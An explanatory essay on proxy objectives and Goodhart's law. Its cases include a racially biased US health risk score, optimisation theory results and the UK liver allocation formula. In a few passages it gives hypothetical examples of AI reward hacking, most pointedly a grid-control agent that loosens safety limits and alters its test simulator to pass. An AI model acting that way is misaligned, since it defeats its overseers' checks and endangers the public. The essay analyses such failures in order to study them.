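# Proxy objectives and the failure of centralised, optimised decision systems

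## Proxies, and what changes when one system decides for everyone

A decision system is a rule, formula or computer program that settles individual cases for an organisation, such as which patient receives a donated liver, which bus collects a child, or how much an insurer gets for covering a pensioner. It can only work towards something that somebody has written down or measured. Its owners usually want something broader, so they give it a stand-in, a number or rule that tends to move with what they want but sometimes doesn't.

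How far the damage spreads depends on how many people rely on the same system. A badly chosen measure in one office harms that office's clients, but in a program that serves a whole country it harms people everywhere on the same day. The program's owners can also correct it everywhere just as quickly.

### The basic terms

Suppose a city uses a program to dispatch ambulances. A system's *true objective* is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve, which here is that people survive emergencies. The program cannot count the lives that a faster ambulance would have saved, so the city tells it to maximise the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. That share is the *proxy objective*, or proxy, which is the measurable quantity or written rule that a system pursues in place of the true objective. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the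 relationship as G = M + ξ, where G is the intended goal, M is the proxy and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them.

*Misspecification* is a gap, present in the design from the start, between the proxy and the true objective. The eight-minute rule has this gap, because an ambulance that reaches a cardiac arrest in two minutes scores no better than one that takes seven. How much the gap matters depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a system searches for options that score well on its proxy. A program that compares a million ways of stationing the ambulances applies more pressure than a manager who tries three.

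Other failures can happen even when the objective has no flaw. A *glitch* is a fault in software, data or operation that makes a system depart from its design, as when a corrupted map sends crews to the wrong street. *Gaming* means that people change their behaviour or records to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure, as when a crew presses the "arrived" button two streets early to meet the eight-minute rule. An *attack* is an input or strategy chosen deliberately to make a system fail, such as a burst of hoax calls that draws every ambulance to one side of the city. *Reward hacking* means that a trained AI system raises its own score without doing the intended task. For example, if the city trained its dispatch program by trial and error, rewarding it for a high score, the program might learn to close late calls as "cancelled" so that they drop out of the count.

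These distinctions matter because each problem needs a different fix. A new map would fix the glitch but leave the eight-minute rule as crude as before. Auditing the arrival button may stop the gaming, but it won't help a patient whose heart stopped seven minutes ago.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that early work by the British economist Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett suggested quite a stable relationship between money, output and prices. Central banks then began to steer by monetary targets, and the relationship broke down. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by an authority trying to use it for control. A first-person account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart’s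 law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line". The version most people know comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar conclusion in a paper presented in 1974 and published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. His examples included police departments that failed to record some complaints because they were under pressure to solve a high proportion of crimes. The name "Goodhart's law" now covers several different mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim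 and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out to separate.

### A health score that predicted spending

A proxy can also fail when nobody games it and the software works exactly as designed. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software that gives each patient a risk score, and they offer places to the patients with the highest scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Such tools score roughly 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates.

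The software used each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs from a year of insurance claims. It left out race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and that prediction was the score. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their primary care doctors, who saw some background information and decided whether to enrol them.

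The programmes' owners wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. They assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the score's developers then used future cost as a proxy for need. Cost was convenient because it appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The choice was also reasonable, since sicker people do cost more on average and one aim of the programmes was to save money.

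But a medical bill records the care a person received, which can be much less than the care they needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues also held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the causes, Black patients were on average sicker than White patients with the same costs.

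Obermeyer and colleagues could test this because they had the score's inputs, its outputs and the patients' medical records. Their sample held 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, from 2013 to 2015. The test asks whether patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y whatever their race:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

The researchers ran the test with two outcomes, cost and health. The score nearly passed for cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures stayed close at the top of the range. The score failed for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure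 and anaemia. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted cost, which it was designed to predict, would have found little wrong.

To show the size of the problem, the researchers simulated swapping White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients who would automatically get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

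That second figure is often quoted but easy to misread, because it comes from exchanging patients whose illnesses the researchers already knew. A working score has to predict illness from the previous year's claims, so the team ran a more practical test by training three new models. They built all three in the same way, without using race, and changed only the quantity each one predicted. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and measured the results on the remaining third.

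| Quantity the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which is a loss if the aim is to save money. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It gives mild and grave conditions equal weight, and using it to select patients relies on the untested assumption that the sickest gain most from the programme.

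After the study, the researchers contacted the company that made the software, which had not been involved. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and also found that at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the company then kept the model and its inputs but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

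### What has happened to such scores since

The paper did not name the software, but press reports identified it as Impact Pro, from the health services company Optum. Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost when they select patients. The study's data show that doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the error. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

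New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Optum meanwhile worked with the researchers on a correction. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, as saying it was "truly inconceivable" that competitors' products were free of the problem.

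It is unclear what the Optum score predicts today. Similar tools are still often designed to predict medical spending, according to the 2024 paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also confirmed the remedy, using a different statistic to compare the Black and White patients in a model's high-risk group. They differed significantly when the model predicted cost, and the difference disappeared when it predicted chronic conditions.

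A separate reform, removing race as an input to clinical formulas, has moved faster. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have stopped using such formulas. This reform would not have fixed the Optum score, which never used race. Detecting a badly chosen prediction target requires an audit against patients' health. Institutions would have to require such audits, but Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that American health care is adopting AI faster than it builds the governance to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

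### One design or a hundred

The Optum score was a *single design*, meaning one model, rule or program that makes the decisions in many places. Every hospital that bought it got the same definition of need. If each hospital had written its own score, some would have used cost to measure need, and others might have used something better or worse.

Suppose 100 offices each decide 1,000 cases, 100,000 in all, and any design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that affects every case decided under it. If each office has its own design and the flaws are independent, the number of flawed offices follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 100 × 0.05 = 5 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. At 1,000 cases per office, flaws affect 5,000 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,200.

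If all the offices share one design, there is a 95% chance that no case is affected by the flaw and a 5% chance that all 100,000 are. The average number of affected cases is again 5,000, but the standard deviation is 100,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21,800, which is ten times as large.

| | 100 independent designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases affected | 5,000 | 5,000 |
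| Standard deviation | about 2,200 | about 21,800 |
| Chance that every case is affected | practically nil | 5% |
| Chance that no case is affected | 0.6% | 95% |

Sharing a design therefore doesn't change the expected number of bad decisions, but it concentrates them in one rare event. If each wrong decision does the same harm however many others there are, shared and independent designs are equally bad on average. Often, though, the harm grows faster than the number of errors, because the institutions that correct mistakes have limited capacity. Suppose an appeals tribunal can rehear 10,000 cases. With independent designs, there is about a 1% chance that the errors exceed that limit, and on average only about 18 people go without a remedy. With one shared design, the chance is 5%, but the tribunal then has 90,000 cases too many, so on average 4,500 people go without a remedy.

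Real systems mostly fall between these extremes. Separate teams buy the same data, copy one another's methods and hire from the same universities, so their designs have *correlated errors*, meaning mistakes that tend to fall on the same cases because the decisions share a cause. If the correlation between the flaws in any two designs is ρ (rho), the standard deviation becomes 1,000 × √(4.75 × (1 + 99ρ)). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 2,200 to about 7,200. A hundred offices that buy scores from different companies get little protection if every company predicts cost.

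Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, and *polyculture* when they rely on different ones. A third arrangement, an *ensemble*, is a single decision rule that combines the outputs of several different algorithms. Researchers disagree about which of these serves people best, and the calculation so far leaves out the main advantages of a shared design.

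With 100 designs, the chance that at least one has a serious flaw is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, so some people will almost certainly get bad decisions. Each office has only its own budget for finding flaws, but offices that share a design can pool their money. Suppose each office can pay for one review, and a review has a 10% chance of catching a serious flaw. One review per design lowers each design's chance of a flaw from 5% to 4.5%, so the average number of affected cases falls from 5,000 to 4,500. If all 100 reviews go to one shared design and work independently, a flaw has almost no chance of surviving, and the average falls below one case.

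That result depends heavily on the reviews being independent. If half of all serious flaws are instead of a kind that no reviewer looks for, the shared design still has fewer affected cases on average (2,500 against 4,750), but it has a 2.5% chance of failing everyone. Misspecification is often a flaw of this kind, because reviewers tend to take the proxy as given. If a hundred reviewers had checked the Optum score against actual spending, all of them would probably have passed it.

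A shared design is also easier to repair. If an office has a 1% chance each month of noticing a flaw in its design, an office on its own will take 100 months on average to notice it. If 100 offices share the design, there is a 63% chance that at least one will notice in a given month, and a single correction then reaches them all. But offices with different designs can compare results, and an office that treats similar people quite differently from its neighbours has a reason to look for the cause. Offices that share a design all make the same mistake, so comparing their results doesn't reveal it.

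## When optimising a proxy defeats its purpose

A shared system can usually search far more options than a single office could, which its owners often see as an advantage. Searching more options raises the proxy score, but the effect on the true objective depends on the kind of error in the proxy. In simple cases, this effect can be calculated exactly.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a ministry has money for one new clinic and uses a program to choose among 100 sites. Each site has a true value that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The program has no access to that value, so it picks the site with the highest score, M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is now the amount by which the score overstates it. This error is independent and also standard normal.

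The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5. The scores have twice the variance of such draws, so the winning score averages √2 × 2.5, or about 3.5. The winning site is worth only about half of that, 1.8. Merit and luck vary equally here, so on average they contribute equally to a high score:

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = M/2

If the program searches 10,000 sites instead, the winner scores about 5.4 and delivers about 2.7. The shortfall grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the ministry still gets a better clinic.

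Smith and Winkler (2006) named this shortfall the "optimizer's curse". It arises even if no single estimate is biased, because choosing the highest score favours options whose scores are too high by chance. For example, if three sites are all worth exactly zero, the highest of their three scores still averages 0.85. The shortfall shrinks when the true values lie further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their original figures.

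Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls harder on the less reliable ones. In the clinic example it halves every score, which corrects the overestimation but leaves the choice of site unchanged. The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. A site that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. A site that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.0, so it is the better choice. Analysts rarely know in advance how widely the true values vary, but hierarchical Bayesian methods can estimate this from the whole set of options. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a paper with overlapping content applied such methods a year after Smith and Winkler.

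The result doesn't depend much on the error being independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* covers the case where the two are jointly normal and correlated. The true value then keeps rising with the score as long as it varies more than the error. Among the few top candidates, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero. The score is then little help in picking the best of them, but as a group they keep improving as scores rise.

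The assumption that matters is the normal distribution itself, under which very large errors almost never happen.

### When large errors are common

Real records contain misplaced decimal points, duplicated entries and fraud. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve (formally, if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential).

Suppose everything else in the clinic example stays the same, but the error now has the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, but the density falls off as a power of x. An error above 5 now occurs at about one in 620 sites, compared with about one in 3.5 million under the normal distribution.

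| Sites searched | Winning score, normal error | True value delivered, normal error | Winning score, power-law error | True value delivered, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With power-law errors, searching through a million sites does little better than picking one at random. The winner is almost always a site with an enormous error. A difference of two or three points in true value hardly affects which site wins when one of them has an error of 80.

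*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value returns to the average of all the options, which is what a random choice would give. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

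El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe a middle case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where a true value between 0 and 1 is measured with an exponentially distributed error. Once the required score is high enough, raising it further does not change the expected true value, so extra search wastes effort but does no damage.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) sorts such results into three regimes by how heavy the error's tail is relative to the true value's. More optimisation still helps in the benign regime, is useless in the weak regime, and reduces the true value in the strong regime. The power-law columns in the table fall in the strong regime, although even there the program never does worse than a random choice.

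Selecting by a proxy can do worse than selecting at random only if the proxy's error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As the score required for selection rises, the program increasingly selects those options, and the expected true value falls without limit. Comparing the error's average and variance across good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

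They also simulated a less contrived case, a recommendation program that adjusts what it shows a user based on the user's answers. The recommendations gradually change what the user likes, and the measure of success underestimated this effect. The researchers sampled 100,000 versions of the program, which differed in how strongly they reacted to each answer. Across these versions, the measure and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score (61,099) had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

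El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for when selecting by a proxy score may start to backfire, assuming that errors follow a power law and the true value has fixed limits. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, the risk begins when the chosen fraction falls below about √(ρ⁻² − 1). For a correlation of 0.8, which would satisfy many organisations, that threshold is 75%. For 0.99 it is about 14%, and safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

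Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance whether a general-purpose AI system has errors like these, because developers cannot write down the true objective and so cannot measure how far the proxy departs from it. They conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default, and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and a score with a fixed maximum rules out the unlimited errors that the worst results require. Heavy-tailed error can also be partly tested for, because it normally makes the score heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is only partly reassuring, because their guarantee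 for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, which they think is probably untrue of real reward models. The practical lesson for the owner of an ordinary decision system is to check the data whenever one option scores far above the rest.

### When the proxy leaves something out

So far the proxy has measured the right thing with random error, but many proxies measure only part of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

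In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's overall utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so past some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

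Their example is a program that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers count only revenue and engagement.

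Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. Let revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the program moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, because those two were low and easy to improve. It peaks at 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. The program continues past this point because the proxy can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

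One of their theorems explains the zeros. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

The main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Choose any level of utility, however low. Under two conditions, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below that level:

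- The feasible states with at least that much utility form a *compact* set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof extends the argument about zeros. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor is low enough, the system can still cut the omitted attribute from there and improve its score, so the state with the maximum proxy score must lie outside the acceptable set. The set must be compact for every level of utility, which it is if, for example, each attribute brings steadily diminishing returns relative to its cost.

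Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then prove that two changes can prevent the loss. The first is to forbid the system from altering anything the proxy omits, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the example this would be safe but useless, because users have no attention to spare and so the ranking could not change at all.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources it uses. At regular intervals, people replace the proxy with one that counts the attributes whose sensitivity is currently highest. In the example, those are revenue and engagement at first. If the program treats each pair of attributes alike, utility rises until all four reach 5. The method is guaranteed to raise utility only if the system doesn't waste resources and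 moves slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If the system might waste resources, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If at each step the system trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others constant, it converges to the best feasible state.

### A philosopher's objection

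In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the general worry but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for it. Compactness is neither necessary nor sufficient for proxy optimisation to go wrong.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. Maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25. People end up worse off if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. The theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bound on beauty is low enough, and zero is too high in this example.

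Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how low utility can go. For example, compressing the same utility function into the range from 0 to 1 breaks compactness, but it keeps every state in the same order of preference, and optimising the proxy still leads to the same lopsided world.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
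- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started.

Actual Balance gives the right answer in both versions of the example. A world with no beauty has a utility of at most 4.25, which is below 6 but above 4. The condition comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, since it already rules out every state where that feature is at its minimum. Still, the owners of a system can check the condition without much mathematics. A hospital could ask whether any improvement in its waiting times would make up for having no nurses on the wards at night.

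Both this argument and the original theorem describe the end state of optimisation, but not how long it takes to reach. They also assume that the system can keep sacrificing what the proxy omits to increase what it measures. A program that schedules buses can do this within the limits of its fleet, but one that only ranks a fixed list of patients has much less room to do so because it cannot change the patients.

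Neth doubts the remedies too. People usually leave a feature out because they cannot measure it, so they can hardly hold it constant or calculate its sensitivity. Neth prefers the more modest procedure of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires someone to notice the decline and know that the system caused it, both of which Neth admits can be difficult.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

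If an incomplete proxy is dangerous, its designers could try to make it more complete. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much information that would take for a highly capable AI agent (a system that acts on its own to achieve an objective). Their results apply to *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

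Marklund and colleagues compare a robot with random, untrained controls to a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is far more dangerous, because it would rearrange the world to suit its goal. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold V. They set V between the performance of the two robots, so only the competent robot is catastrophic in their model.

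An agent in the model knows its environment and finds the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward. To keep its performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true objective:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ q)

Here q is roughly the value that results from pursuing an arbitrary goal (its average plus half a standard deviation). D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V differs from one that lands heads with probability q. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The quantity p is this average for the most attainable outcome.

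D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may not be able to reach that outcome. If any given outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound requires a proxy of at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for an agent that maintains a company's software. They treat an outcome as the complete record of future requests, data and logs, so describing one might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. But D would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were as rare as about one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

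The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about any other. But human preferences about different outcomes are related. A power grid operator who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them, and can rule them out in a sentence.

Marklund and colleagues anticipate this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes that have the same reward. Grouping lowers the bound only if a group is easier to reach than a single outcome. They argue that it often won't be, because similar outcomes can usually be reached in the same circumstances. That is reasonable for near-identical outcomes but much less so for broad groups. "The lights stay on all year" covers countless histories, and an agent needs to reach only one of them. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about preferences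 that are hard to summarise than as an estimate for any existing system.

A short rule can also miss a great deal. In another of their examples, an agent runs the software of an electricity grid, and its owners reward it for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The owners could forbid this trick if they thought of it, but they would also have to anticipate every other way the agent could earn the reward while making the grid less safe.

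### Why a weaker optimiser can be more useful

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers can supply, there is a proxy they can specify and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless defaults. The only extra condition is some chance that those defaults differ in how well they serve the true objective.

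Suppose an agent picks at random among the harmless actions, and we then shift the odds slightly towards those that score higher on the proxy. For a small shift, the change in true value is proportional to the covariance between proxy score and true value among the harmless actions, so people gain if that covariance is even slightly positive. A positive covariance among these actions doesn't protect people from a stronger agent, which moves from familiar actions to extreme ones, where the proxy may no longer track the true objective.

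The clinic example with power-law errors follows the same pattern. With the same proxy, a search of 100 sites delivers 1.3 and a search of 10,000 delivers 0.3. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who trained language models against imperfect reward models have also seen true performance rise and then fall.

Developers limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early or by penalising a system for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Both methods lose some of the benefit that a more capable system could provide. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the proxy from people's feedback might avoid that loss, but their theorems cover only proxies fixed in advance.

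Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some level of pressure is useful, but it gives no way to calculate that level and no minimum size for the gain. The proxy score can't show where pressure stops being useful either, because it keeps rising past that point. The owners need a separate check on the true objective, such as the medical records that revealed the flaw in the Optum score.

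## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: one score for the whole country

More people in the United Kingdom need a liver transplant than there are donated livers available. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, counted 781 patients on the liver waiting list in its 2024/25 annual report. Until 2018 a patient's chances depended partly on geography, because the agency offered a liver first to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital. Doctors there chose the recipient, mainly by estimating who needed it most.

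On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant began offering most livers from donors after brain death through a single national list. A formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, ranks the adults on that list each time a liver becomes available. The agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page lists two expected results, more years of life from the donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict, and much of the dispute about the score is over which aim it serves.

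### What the score counts

Organ allocation rules usually rank patients by need, utility or benefit. Ranking by need gives the liver to whoever would die soonest without it, even if the transplant is unlikely to work. Ranking by utility gives it to whoever would live longest afterwards, even if that person could safely wait. Ranking by benefit gives it to whoever would gain the most survival time from it. A working group recommended the benefit principle in November 2014. NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy defines benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

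The agency's statisticians compared the three principles before choosing one. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then used data from patients not included in building the models to simulate who would have received livers under each principle. The benefit score did best when judged by deaths on the list and total years of life.

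British policy also measures success from the day a patient joins the list, as *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains. A scheme that counted only survival after surgery could improve its results by choosing healthier patients, and its figures would leave out the people who died waiting.

For each patient the formula predicts two survival curves. S₁(t) is the chance of being alive t days from now after receiving the liver on offer, and S₀(t) is the chance of being alive without a transplant. The score adds up the difference between the curves over five years, or about 1,826 days:

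score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

The score is the number of extra days the patient can expect to live within the next five years with the transplant. Someone certain to die tomorrow without the liver and to survive five years with it would score close to the maximum of 1,826.

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to the Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) count 28 inputs to the score, seven describing the donor and 21 the patient. The inputs include age, the cause of the liver disease and blood tests such as bilirubin, creatinine and sodium. The scheme uses a separate pair of models for patients with liver cancer.

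The statisticians developed the original models in 2014. According to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's May 2020 paper on updates to the score, the models for patients without cancer used 3,859 registrations from 2006 to 2012. The cancer models used only 660, from 2009 to 2012.

### How many transplants the score decides

The score does not decide who receives every liver. Super-urgent patients, who are in immediate danger, come before everyone else. The computer assigns a random tenth of the livers that reach the non-urgent stage to people with unusual reasons for needing a transplant ("variant syndromes"), whom it ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped (donation after circulatory death) still go to individual centres, which choose the recipients.

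According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), British surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. In 2,389 of them, or about 36%, the score had selected the recipient by name. This estimate slightly understates the score's role, because the 2,389 figure leaves out some weeks in 2020. From 27 March to 9 July of that year, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency stopped making offers to named patients and let centres give livers to any patient in urgent need.

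Doctors can also refuse an offer, but they can't move a patient up the ranking. Patients who received any named offers typically had two, but 69 had eleven or more, and one had 34. If every centre declines a liver for its named patients, a fast-track system offers it again, and 777 livers went to recipients that way.

### Why older patients score higher

The national score tends to put older patients ahead of younger ones, even though it measures years gained and a patient of 30 usually has more years to gain from a new liver than a patient of 65.

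In 2024 researchers published a modelling study of patients with chronic liver disease who had attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the British waiting list. The researchers combined each patient's age and blood results with representative synthetic data for the other inputs, and calculated the score. The medians were:

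| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group was no sicker than the younger group by the usual measures. Both had a median of 56 on the UK End-Stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which estimates severity mostly from blood tests, and two other severity scores used abroad did not differ by age either.

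Nearly all of the gap in benefit comes from the predictions of what happens without a transplant. Those predictions differ between the groups by 598 days, while the predictions with a transplant differ by only 26. NHS Blood and Transplant's own analysis of newer data, in the May 2020 paper, is consistent with this. Age was statistically significant for survival on the waiting list, but had no significant effect of its own on survival after a transplant.

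A 30-year-old is likely to live longer after a successful transplant than a 65-year-old. Their prospects look alike in the formula because it counts only five years of survival, and most recipients of either age live at least that long.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 more years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 with. (The figures without a transplant match the medians in the table, and the others are invented.) The younger patient gains 27.6 years and the older one 11.3. With a five-year limit, each patient's survival after a transplant counts as five years, so the younger patient's gain shrinks to 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 years, the older patient's shrinks to 5 − 0.7 = 4.3, and the 65-year-old gets the liver.

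A somewhat longer limit would not reverse this order. With a ten-year limit, the older patient still leads by 9.3 to 7.6. The two are equal only at 13.7 years, well beyond the period for which the statisticians had data.

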